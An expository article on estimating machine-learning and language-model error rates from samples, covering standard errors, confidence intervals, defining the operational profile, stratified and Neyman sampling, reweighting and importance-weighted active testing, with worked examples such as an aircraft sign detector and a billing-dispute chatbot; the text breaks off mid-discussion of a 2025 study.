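# Estimating a machine-learning model's error rate when its inputs cannot be enumerated

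## What an error rate is when the inputs cannot be listed

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a question, and returns an output, such as a label or an answer. An output that doesn't meet the stated criterion is an error, which reliability engineers call a failure. The model's error rate is the probability that it makes an error on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution, which describes which inputs occur and how often. Buyers and regulators want to know the error rate before they rely on a model. For most models in use, nobody can calculate it exactly, so they have to estimate it by testing the model on a sample of inputs.

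Language models have too many possible inputs to test them all. They read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens to choose from at each position, a 200-token prompt can take 100,000²⁰⁰ forms, which is 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A machine that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10²⁷ by now. Most possible prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10²⁰⁰ prompts would remain. The number of possible colour images 224 pixels square, with 256 brightness levels for each of three colours, is larger still, at more than 360,000 digits.

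### A sum over all inputs

The error rate has an exact definition all the same. Write P(x) for the probability that the next input is x, and let e(x) equal 1 if the model errs on x and 0 if it does not. Then

error rate = Σ P(x) · e(x), summed over every possible input x.

The error rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs the model gets wrong. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines the failure probability of a neural network for aircraft this way, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) writes the same sum for the safety systems of industrial plants. Statisticians call this sum an expectation, meaning a probability-weighted average, because it scores each input 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if the model gets it right, then averages the scores by how probable each input is.

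Suppose a program sorts a company's post, of which 95% is printed and 5% handwritten, and misreads every handwritten item but no printed ones. Its error rate is 5%. At a second company, where 40% of the post is handwritten, the same program has an error rate of 40%. Zhao makes this point about software in general: two people can run the same program and face different probabilities of failure, because one of them rarely gives it the inputs that trigger the fault. An error rate therefore depends on both the model and the distribution of its inputs. The distribution that matters in the end is the one in actual use, called the deployment distribution or, among engineers, the operational profile.

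The weights also explain why a count of known faults is a poor substitute for an error rate. Zhao recalls Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. The calculation is only illustrative, but the same reasoning applies to models, where a patient tester can collect thousands of inputs that cause errors and still not know whether users will ever send one.

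### Where the chance comes from

A program with nothing random in it can still have a probability of error, because chance determines which inputs it receives. Pai's example is a neural network that looks for No Entry signs in the view from a taxiing aircraft, so that the system around it can warn the pilots. The network no longer changes once training ends, so if it misses the sign in one image, it will miss it in that image every time. Whether it fails on the next image depends on which image the camera delivers. Likewise, the marbles in a bag never change colour, but the next one drawn has a definite probability of being red. Zhao adds that the assessor does not know which inputs trigger failures, and is therefore uncertain about the program as well as its future use.

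Many language models add a second source of randomness. They compute a probability for every possible next token and then pick one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. For these models, e(x) becomes the probability that the model errs on input x, and the rest of the sum is unchanged.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the model's answers to a given question. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. Asking each question many times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise. How much this reduces the total variance depends on the questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the probability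 of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. One third of the variance then comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from randomness in the answers, so repeated asking can remove at most two thirds.

### Observed rate, limit and probability

Suppose testers draw 1,000 inputs and find 80 errors. The observed error rate is 8%, and it describes those 1,000 tests. Another 1,000 draws might give 73 errors, or 91. If the testers kept drawing forever, the fraction of errors would approach a fixed value, called the limiting relative frequency. The probability of error is the sum given above, which nobody has computed.

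The law of large numbers connects the three. As the number of independent draws from one distribution grows, the chance that the observed rate differs from the probability by more than any given margin shrinks towards zero. This does not require later tests to make up for early bad luck. Twenty surplus errors in the first 1,000 tests raise the observed rate by 2 percentage points at that stage, but by only 0.002 points after a million tests, even if no later shortfall offsets them. Pai defines the failure probability as the limiting frequency, while other accounts of probability treat the limit as a consequence of something more basic. This philosophical dispute does not affect the arithmetic.

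The law applies to random draws from a population, and a published test does not always have one. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). Data noise does not matter to someone who cares only about the fixed set, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions the authorities publish in advance. Most evaluators want the wider figure, and to get it Miller assumes that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". This assumption is often generous, because people choose benchmark questions, frequently for their difficulty, and the chosen set may not resemble a random sample of anything a user would ask.

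### How far a sample can miss

By the law of large numbers, the observed error rate approaches the true rate as the number of draws grows. The standard error measures how far apart the two typically are after a given number of draws.

Score each test 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and write p for the true error rate. The average score is then p. With probability p the score is 1, which lies at a squared distance of (1 − p)² from that average. With probability 1 − p it is 0, at a squared distance of p². The variance is the average squared distance:

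p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of errors in n tests has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n, to turn it into a fraction, divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

In practice, testers use the observed rate in place of the unknown p. The formula also covers a model that samples its outputs, if each drawn input gets one response, because the score is still 1 or 0 and its average is still p.

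Estimation is possible because the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), does not depend on the size of the input space. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so the standard error is at most 1/(2√n), or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 draws. This limit is the same whether the draws come from a drawer of 10,000 index cards, with each card put back before the next draw, or from the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

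A small test may not show which of two models is better. In an example of Wang's, two deterministic models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. The standard deviation of the first model's count is 5 questions, so another draw of questions could easily reverse a lead of two. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, assumes the worst case, an error rate of one half, and estimates that a standard error of one percentage point takes roughly 2,500 samples. A standard error of a tenth of a point would take 250,000.

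A small standard error can still be large relative to the error rate. If the true rate is 2%, then 1,000 draws give a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, more than a fifth of the rate. If the true rate is one in 100,000, then 1,000 draws will contain no errors about 99 times in 100. A random sample also estimates only the average error rate, and it covers too little of the input space to show where the errors lie.

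### What a confidence interval guarantees

Testers usually report a range along with the observed rate. When n is large, the observed rate lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate in about 95% of samples, and Miller accordingly computes a 95% confidence interval as the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 80 errors in 1,000 tests the standard error is 0.86 points and the interval runs from 6.3% to 9.7%. (The formula behaves badly when errors are very few, and statisticians have better ones for that case.)

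The 95% describes the procedure. If a hundred teams each drew their own 1,000 inputs and computed an interval this way, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true rate. The long-run share of intervals that contain the true rate is the procedure's coverage. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that coverage is a property of a long series of intervals computed from valid models, not of any single interval.

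Before the data come in, a 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate. Once the data have produced an interval of 6.3% to 9.7%, it is a common mistake to conclude that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that range. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces this mistake to confusing what is known before the data come in with what is known afterwards. Suppose that ten earlier tests of the same model on the same distribution had all come out close to 5%. The new interval would still be a correctly computed 95% interval, but anyone who knew of the earlier results should suspect that it is one of the few that miss the true rate. To assign a probability to the true rate itself, an analyst has to start from a view of which rates were plausible before the test, which the interval does not include.

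Statistical training does little to prevent people from misreading confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval. About 2% rejected all six, and the more experienced did no better. Critics have questioned the questionnaire's wording, but other surveys found similar misunderstandings. Lee (2026) disputes the strict reading itself in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, pointing out that doctors readily state the probability that a patient who has just tested positive has influenza, though the patient already either has it or does not. But the doctor's figure takes into account how common influenza is, and a confidence interval alone includes no comparable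 information.

### The distribution behind the draws

The derivation of the standard error assumes that no draw affects another, because it adds the variances of the draws, and that every draw comes from the same distribution, because it uses the same p for each. Such draws are called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., and each test is then like one toss of the same biased coin.

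Independence easily fails in video. In Pai's aircraft, a detector looks for signs in twelve successive images, and a further step confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection. The images come from one process, so they are identically distributed, but each closely resembles the one before. In the extreme, a thousand frames from a parked aircraft amount to about one trial. Pai assumes independence to set a target for the detector, but says that nobody may assume it when checking whether the detector meets that target.

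An error rate is defined over a single distribution, but that distribution still has to be chosen. In-distribution error is the error rate on new inputs from the distribution that supplied the training and test data. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) calls this quantity, for one fixed model, the prediction error, and reserves "generalization error" for the average over many models, each trained on a different sample. Pai and many others use "generalization error" for the error of one fixed model. The inputs must be new because error on the training examples usually understates the true rate, sometimes by a wide margin. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) warns that the law of large numbers does not guarantee that training error approaches the true rate. The model was fitted to the training examples, so they are no longer independent draws on which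 to test it.

Out-of-distribution error is the error rate on inputs from some other distribution. It is the same sum with different weights P(x), and the two error rates can differ greatly. Suppose the sign detector misses the sign in 1% of daylight images and 20% of night images. A test on daylight images alone will give an estimate close to 1%, and using a million of them would only narrow the interval around that figure. At an airport where 30% of the images are taken while taxiing at night, the detector misses the sign in 6.7% of images.

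Estimation from a sample therefore depends on two conditions that statistical formulas cannot guarantee. The sample must represent the inputs the model receives in use, as the daylight images did not, and the judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an output is an error, must recognise errors. If a judge misses one error in four and raises no false alarms, a model with a true error rate of 8% will appear to have a rate of about 6%. After a million tests, the 95% interval will run from roughly 5.95% to 6.05%, which excludes the true rate. More observations reduce sampling uncertainty, as Zhao notes, but do not by themselves correct an unrepresentative profile or a biased judge.

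## Stating which error rate is wanted

A model's error rate depends on the users, tasks, settings and standard of correctness. A tester who chooses these after seeing the results can pick the combination with the lowest error rate, so the tester should specify all four in a written claim before the first test.

Zhao sets out such a claim for a hypothetical company whose customers take billing disputes to a language model. The model reads a summary of the customer's account and the company's policy documents. It can recommend that a member of staff take over, but it cannot change the account. The company will accept a given version of the service only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a severe error in one conversation is below 2.5%. Zhao offers the 2.5% as an illustration, not a recommendation. The complete claim involves seven choices:

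| Choice | In the customer-support claim |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Billing disputes from a described population of customers, in the proportions in which they arise |
| Unit | One conversation, from a new dispute to an answer, a handover to staff, abandonment or a limit on length |
| Errors | Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is settled |
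| Version | One fixed combination of model, instructions, document search, filters and permissions |
| Threshold | 2.5% |
| Confidence | 95%, as a one-sided upper bound |
| Validity | A stated period, and a list of changes that require a new assessment |

### Whose inputs

A change in the mix of inputs can triple a model's error rate while the model itself stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o two reading tests. It answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a multiple-choice test at high-school level. Its error rates were therefore 9.1% and 44.8%. The researchers then varied only the assumed share of each kind of question. If one question in ten resembles RACE-H,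 the overall error rate is

0.90 × 9.1% + 0.10 × 44.8% = 12.7%.

If nine in ten do, it is

0.10 × 9.1% + 0.90 × 44.8% = 41.2%.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has error rates of 10.0% and 16.0% on the two tests, so its overall error rate rises only from 10.6% with the first mix to 15.4% with the second. The difference between the two models would be small for a buyer with the first mix and very large for a buyer with the second.

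These mixes were illustrative, and nobody had measured them in use. The GPT-4o score on RACE-H also looks odd, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored higher on the same test, at 82.0%, while the paper's description of its own plots ranks the two models the other way round. The example is therefore more reliable as arithmetic than as evidence about GPT-4o. It also applies to anyone who pools all the questions and reports the average. Pooling here would give RACE-H a weight of 51.7% only because it has slightly more questions than BoolQ.

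The paper's method, HIP-LLM, makes the weights explicit. It divides a model's work into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into narrower types of task. For each type, the analyst combines the count of correct answers with a prior belief about the model's accuracy. Because any single prior is hard to defend, the analyst repeats the calculation over a range of priors and reports the range of results. Types within a domain share evidence, so a poor result on one type of coding task lowers the estimated accuracy on another. The analyst then weights each type by its share of use.

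To estimate those shares, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, divide the inputs into groups by difficulty and, where a log of past use exists, count the requests in each. If m of M logged requests belong to a group, they put its expected share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). The analyst chooses s, which acts as a number of extra requests of unknown type. The lower figure assumes that none of these belong to the group, and the upper figure assumes that all do. With s = 2 and 2 of 10 logged requests in the group, the range is 17% to 33%. With 200 of 1,000, it is 20.0% to 20.2%. The second range is too narrow to be the only allowance for uncertainty, because the log is a sample and the standard error of a 20% share in 1,000 requests is 1.3 percentage points.

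A new service has no log, so its owner has to declare what share of requests will fall in each group. Tunctürk and colleagues did this in their case study, in which three models read a chemical's official hazard statements from a web page and vote on the answer. They declared that 20% of requests would concern substances with one hazard statement and 80% substances with several. When they let the first share vary from 5% to 35%, the band around the system's error rate widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. They also acknowledge that nobody can tell how many hazard statements a substance has before looking it up, so sorting a log of real requests would require a stand-in that is known beforehand, such as the size of the molecule.

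Error rates can vary within a group even when the groups' shares are accurate. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. If testers type every billing question in one tidy format and customers do not, the estimate can be badly wrong although every group has the correct weight. Deciding how finely to divide the users is a version of what philosophers call the reference class problem.

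### A fixed benchmark or the questions behind it

Many published error rates come from benchmarks, so anyone basing a claim on one must state whether the claim is about benchmark accuracy (on the fixed questions) or generalized accuracy (on all similar questions). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) estimates both. The best estimate may be the same for each, but the uncertainty is wider for generalized accuracy.

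The reason lies in the two kinds of noise. Suppose a benchmark has n questions and the model answers each one k times. Write B for the variance between questions (data noise) and W for the average variance between answers to the same question (prediction noise). Then

standard error of benchmark accuracy = √( W / (nk) )

standard error of generalized accuracy = √( B / n + W / (nk) ).

The first formula omits B because data noise does not affect a fixed set of questions. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. With 200 questions and ten answers to each, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 2.2 for generalized accuracy. Collecting more answers per question would shrink the first toward zero, but the second cannot fall below 2.0 unless the tester adds questions.

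Keller and colleagues applied the distinction to 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can be clearly better on the published questions without good evidence that it would be better on new ones. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

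The report also uses a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model. It gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the questions. It can also distinguish kinds of unreliability that an average doesn't show. Language models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on a test of logical fallacies, but they tended to get a given table problem consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to the same fallacy question varied more.

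Generalized accuracy still concerns only questions like those in the benchmark. A precise figure for science questions doesn't help a company that wants to know how well a model handles billing disputes, unless the company can show how accuracy on one relates to accuracy on the other.

### What counts as one trial

For the billing service, a trial could be one reply or one whole dispute, which may take several replies. The error rate per reply does not determine the rate per dispute. If 1% of replies contain an error and each dispute takes ten replies, the share of disputes with at least one error could be as low as 1%, if every reply in those disputes is wrong, or as high as 10%, if no dispute has more than one error. Independent errors would give 9.6%. A company that cares about disputes should therefore test whole disputes and decide in advance how to count customers who give up halfway.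 For systems that run continuously, such as self-driving cars, engineers often use events per mile or per hour instead.

The error rate can depend heavily on the unit, as the chemical study shows. Seven of its substances had several hazard statements, and the researchers tested each one in ten runs. The vote of the three models was wrong in one of the 70 runs, an observed error rate of 1.4%. If the unit is the substance, the rate is one in seven, or 14%, when a single wrong run counts as an error, and zero when most of a substance's runs must be wrong.

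A buyer may also want to know the chance of completing many tasks without an error, which is how Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability. If tasks are independent and the error rate p is known, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 2.5%, the chance is 78% for ten conversations and 8% for a hundred. The researchers limit their definition to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because a model that remembers earlier exchanges can carry a mistake from one task to the next.

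### Which outputs are errors

In the chemical study, an output was correct only if its list of hazard statements matched the official record exactly. The weakest model failed 30 of its 70 runs on the substances with several statements, each time by leaving out one statement. A second model failed 7 of 69 runs, each time by returning no statements at all. Both failures are errors under this strict criterion. A user who would notice a blank answer but not a missing statement might consider the incomplete list more dangerous.

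Refusals raise a similar problem. Zhao describes how Zhou and colleagues sorted answers from three families of language models into correct, avoidant and incorrect. Models adapted to follow instructions were more often correct, but they avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Whether such a model has the lower error rate depends in part on whether "I don't know" counts as an error. In the billing service, a company that wants to cut costs might count a handover to staff as a failure, while one that wants to avoid bad advice might count it as a success.

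One solution is to report a rate for each definition. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this with 9,000 responses from each model to the same 90 prompts, then multiplies each rate by the expected number of queries. At a million queries, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 expected incidents and a rate of 0.01% means 100. The paper presents this calculation as a first approximation that assumes independent queries under fixed conditions. Correlated failures would give the same expected total but would arrive in bursts.

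The claim also needs to specify how severe an error must be to count. If awkward phrases and leaked account numbers both count, a single rate will mostly reflect the awkward phrases. Zhao avoids this by counting only errors at or above severity 3 on a written scale. The judge applies that scale to actual conversations, and the judge's own mistakes are a separate source of error.

### The version, the threshold and the confidence

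The error rate of a language-model service depends on everything that shapes its output. For the billing service, this includes the model, its standing instructions, the documents it can search, the filters on its answers and the settings for choosing tokens. A product name may not identify all of these. Tunctürk and colleagues report that they accessed two of their models by general names rather than dated versions, so anyone who repeats the test later may be testing a different model. Zhao also recommends recording the judge's version separately, because a new judge can change the measured rate even when the service has not changed.

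In the billing claim, the 2.5% threshold is the highest rate of severe errors the company will tolerate, and the 95% confidence level limits the risk of wrongly concluding that the true rate is below that threshold. If the sampling and judging are sound, a one-sided 95% upper bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time, so the company has at most a 5% chance of accepting a service whose true rate is 2.5% or more.

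Suppose the tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. The company does not accept the service because the bound is above the 2.5% threshold, even though the estimate is below it. The true rate may be below 2.5%, but the evidence is too weak to rule out a higher one. If the company had chosen its rule after the test, somebody could easily have argued that 1.8% was good enough.

### From a system requirement to a model requirement

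A threshold can also be calculated when the model is part of a larger system with its own safety target. Pai does this for the detector that looks for No Entry signs from a taxiing aircraft. The pilots' own lookout remains the main protection, so the safety assessment treats a faulty warning as a minor hazard, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Engineers then divide this allowance among the components. The assessment, which Pai takes largely from an earlier study, allots the sign-detecting component 4 in 10,000 per flight and halves that to allow for an average of two signs and four hours per flight. It is easy to confuse units in such a calculation. Pai applies the resulting limit of 2 in 10,000 to each taxi operation, but if the halving is there to allow for the second sign, the limit would more naturally apply to each sign.

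The number of images, 12, depends on how often the detector processes an image and on the time available to react, given a taxiing speed of up to 30 knots, a pilot reaction time of three seconds and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. The component needs at least 6 detections to confirm a sign, so it misses the sign when detection fails on 7 or more of the 12 images.

Write q for the probability that the detector misses the sign in one image, and suppose that the misses are independent. The probability of exactly i misses is C(12, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images fail. The component's miss rate is the sum of these terms from i = 7 to i = 12. For q = 0.1, in units of 1 in 100,000:

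- seven misses: 4.68
- eight misses: 0.32
- nine or more misses: 0.02
- total: about 5.0

If the detector misses the sign in one image out of ten, the component therefore misses about one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the permitted rate. The sum reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when q is about 0.124, so Pai's requirement of 0.1 leaves a margin.

The 0.1 is an error rate only for images that contain a sign, because the derivation ignores false alarms. An error rate over all images would be almost useless. If one image in a hundred contains a sign, a program that never reports a sign has an overall error rate of 1% but misses every sign.

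The calculation holds only if misses are independent across images. If the 12 images always succeeded or failed together, perhaps because glare hid the sign throughout the approach, the per-image miss rate would still be 0.1, but the component would miss one sign in ten. That is about 2,000 times as many as the binomial sum predicts and 500 times the limit. Much weaker dependence is enough to break the requirement. The component would reach the limit if conditions in one taxi operation in about 6,700 made the detector miss the sign in every image, even if misses were independent in all the others. Those rare operations would raise the per-image miss rate by less than 0.02 percentage points, which a test on individual images would be unlikely to detect.

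Pai accepts that the images are correlated, and assumes independence only when setting the requirements, not when verifying them. Pai defends this by arguing that these requirements meet the safety target by construction, and that random failure lies between the best case, where the detector is always right, and the worst, where it fails consistently.

The defence works only if the verification covers both the original limit of 2 in 10,000 and the per-image figure derived from it. Pai asks for both, but the requirements meet the safety target "by construction" only when misses are independent. If they are not, a detector could satisfy the 0.1 requirement on a very large set of images and still fail the pilots far too often. To check the original limit, testers have to count each approach to a sign, with its 12 related images, as one trial.

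## Drawing the test inputs

A claim such as the one for the billing service is about a particular population of inputs, which testers have to sample. Testers who want to find errors look for inputs likely to cause them, while those who want to estimate how often errors occur draw inputs at random, in the proportions in which users send them.

### Finding errors and estimating their rate

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, distinguish debug testing, which searches for errors, from operational testing, which estimates their rate. Zhao compares the two to a driving lesson and a driving examination. In a lesson, an instructor makes a pupil repeat the hardest manoeuvres to find out what to correct. If the pupil fails 12 of 20 hill starts, that 60% failure rate is not an estimate of how often the pupil's journeys will go wrong.

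A suite of hard cases cannot show how often a model fails in use. The error rate is a sum over inputs, each weighted by its probability in use. When a tester picks inputs because they look difficult, the probability of picking each one is unknown, so no formula can reweight the results to recover the error rate. A model that fails on 40% of a hard suite might fail on 5% of users' requests, or on 0.05%.

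A count of discovered errors can mislead in the same way. Repairing a hundred of the 5,000-year faults in Adams's IBM study would have helped users less than repairing a single five-year fault. Adams could work out how often each fault appeared because IBM charged customers by machine usage, as Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?*. Most fault records include no measure of use.

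Fault counts can also mislead testers about which parts of a program will fail in use. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* describes a major system in which almost all the faults found in testing before release were in modules that then showed almost no faults in operation. Perhaps the testers had repaired those modules well, but either way the early counts predicted later failures poorly.

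Debug testing may still be the better way to improve a program. Frankl and colleagues compared it mathematically with operational testing, asking how reliable a program would be after developers had fixed every failure that each method exposed. Each method produced the more reliable program in some cases. Debug testing does well when testers guess correctly where the important faults are, while operational testing tends to expose the most frequent failures first. But debug testing provides no defensible estimate of the resulting reliability.

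Developers of machine-learning models especially need an estimated error rate because they cannot repair errors one at a time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that when a network mistakes a cat for a dog, there is no line of code to correct. Developers usually retrain the network with more examples, which can change its answers to other inputs. They then need to estimate the error rate again, using inputs they did not add to the training data.

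### Simple random draws from a log

The simplest way to estimate the error rate is to number the disputes in a usage log, pick some with a random-number generator, and judge the model's output on each. Every dispute has the same chance of selection, so the observed error rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate in the whole log, meaning that the estimates would average out to the true rate over all the samples the generator could have picked. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) uses this method as the baseline for testing neural networks. It assumes that there is a large collection of operational inputs and that people can label only a small part of it.

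The estimate is unbiased for future use only if the log has the same mix of inputs as future use and the testers judge everything they draw. If they skip long disputes because the transcripts take too much time, and the model makes errors on long disputes more often, the estimate will be too low. The testers also have to draw the same unit that the claim is about. If the claim is about disputes, drawing replies and then judging the disputes they belong to would give a ten-reply dispute ten times the chance of being selected as a one-reply dispute.

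When the log comes from an earlier version of the model, testers cannot simply replay its conversations to the new version, because customers wrote their later messages in response to the old version's answers. Testers can reuse the opening message and the customer's circumstances, but somebody has to supply the rest of the conversation.

Without a log, testers can draw inputs from a description of expected use, such as the one Wiesbrock builds for automatic trains. The analyst lists the conditions a train may meet, including weather, track layout, signals and people near the line, then states how probable each is and how some depend on others. An algorithm combines these into a single probability distribution, from which testers draw scenarios. The estimated error rate is unbiased only if the analyst's probabilities are right.

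### Stratified sampling

A simple random sample may by chance contain too few inputs of an important kind. Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the inputs into groups, called strata, and drawing a fixed number at random from each. Write w for a stratum's share of use, p for its error rate and n for the number of tests in it. Then

estimated error rate = Σ w · (observed error rate in the stratum)

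standard error = √( Σ w² · p(1 − p) / n ),

with both sums taken over the strata. The estimate is unbiased if the shares are correct, the draws within each stratum are random, and every stratum that occurs in use receives at least one test.

The testers can divide their budget between the strata as they like. In a stratum with weight w, error rate p and n tests, one more test lowers the variance of the overall estimate by about w² · p(1 − p)/n². The best division makes this reduction equal in every stratum, since otherwise moving a test from one stratum to another would lower the variance further. So n should be proportional to w · √(p(1 − p)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. This gives more tests to large strata and to strata where the outcome is harder to predict.

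Suppose that 90% of billing disputes are routine, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are complicated, with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. The table compares four ways to allocate 1,000 tests.

| Design | Routine disputes | Complicated disputes | Errors expected | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 900 | about 100 | 29 | 0.53 |
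| Stratified, in proportion to use | 900 | 100 | 29 | 0.50 |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 691 | 309 | 69 | 0.41 |
| Stratified, mostly complicated | 100 | 900 | 181 | 0.91 |

With Neyman allocation, 1,000 tests are as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,680. If the testers find 7 errors among the 691 routine disputes and 62 among the 309 complicated ones, the estimate is 0.9 × 1.01% + 0.1 × 20.1% = 2.9%. Dividing the 69 errors by 1,000 without applying the weights would give 6.9%.

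The design with mostly complicated disputes exposes six times as many errors as the simple random sample, but its standard error is much larger. Nine-tenths of users' disputes are routine, and 100 tests are too few to estimate the error rate on those precisely. A sample that finds many errors can therefore give an imprecise estimate of their rate, even when the weights are correct.

Neyman allocation depends on the error rate in each stratum, which is unknown before the test. Testers can guess these rates or estimate them with a small pilot, and a poor guess makes the final estimate less precise but does not bias it. But if the pilot finds no errors in a stratum, the rule would give that stratum no tests, and any errors there would go uncounted. Testers should therefore set a minimum number of tests for every stratum.

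### Reweighting a sample with the wrong mix

Sometimes testers learn only after the test how common each kind of input is. In Wiesbrock's example, a program that tells dogs from cats gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on a random German cat or dog is 90.7%, an error rate of 9.3%. Both testers could have reached this figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs by each animal's true share.

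Reweighting makes an estimate less precise. The tester has only 100 pictures of dogs to represent 43% of all animals, so the standard error of the reweighted estimate is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a simple random sample of 1,000. A simple random sample of about 335 pictures would have been as precise as the reweighted estimate.

Reweighting the test results by kind of input gives an unbiased estimate only if the test inputs of each kind are a random sample of the inputs of that kind that the program will receive. If the tester photographed every dog in daylight, for example, giving dogs more weight does not account for dogs at night. Reweighting also cannot help with kinds of input that the test left out, because there are no results to weight.

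### Choosing which inputs to label

Judging an output often takes far more effort than running the model, so testers may want to focus on inputs they suspect the model will get wrong. Guerriero and colleagues adapt several methods from survey statistics that favor such inputs and still estimate the error rate. The methods use information that needs no label, such as the model's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any possible answer. Errors should be more likely when confidence is low.

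In the simplest of these methods, each of N inputs gets a selection probability π proportional to one minus the model's confidence. The testers make n draws, score each output z as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and compute

estimated error rate = (1/n) · Σ z / (Nπ).

Each selected input contributes z/(Nπ) to the estimate, where z is 1 if the model makes an error and 0 otherwise, N is the number of inputs in the collection, and π is the input's chance of selection. An input with twice the average chance of selection therefore counts half as much. Dividing by π cancels the unequal chances and makes the estimate unbiased. The average value of one term is the sum over all N inputs of π · z/(Nπ), which equals the sum of z divided by N, the true error rate of the collection. Importance sampling uses much the same calculation to help with very rare errors.

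The cancellation works only if every input on which the model errs has a selection probability above zero. If the model is completely confident in a wrong answer, one minus its confidence is zero, and the testers will never draw that input. Very small probabilities can also distort the estimate. If an input with a hundredth of the average chance of selection is drawn and turns out to be an error, it gets a weight of 100. In a sample of 200, that one draw adds 100/200, or 50 percentage points, to the estimate. The method is still unbiased, but a single estimate can be too far off to be useful.

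Adaptive methods, often called active testing in machine learning, use the labels or inputs collected so far to choose the next input. DeepEST draws its first input at random. At each later step, it either draws at random from the remaining inputs or favours suspicious inputs linked to those already in the sample. The random draws matter because they give every remaining input some chance of selection. To estimate the total number of errors in the collection, DeepEST divides each new result by its selection probability and adds the errors already found. It then averages these estimates over the steps. Guerriero and colleagues note that two other methods, PACE and DeepReduce, choose inputs by rules of thumb instead of known probabilities and do not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

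The evidence that these methods improve estimates is mixed. Guerriero and colleagues report that their new methods beat the older ones in almost all their experiments with neural networks. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (2025), Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues tried seven methods on DistilBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They had labels for all the reviews, so they could compare each estimate with the true accuracy. They repeated each test 30 times.

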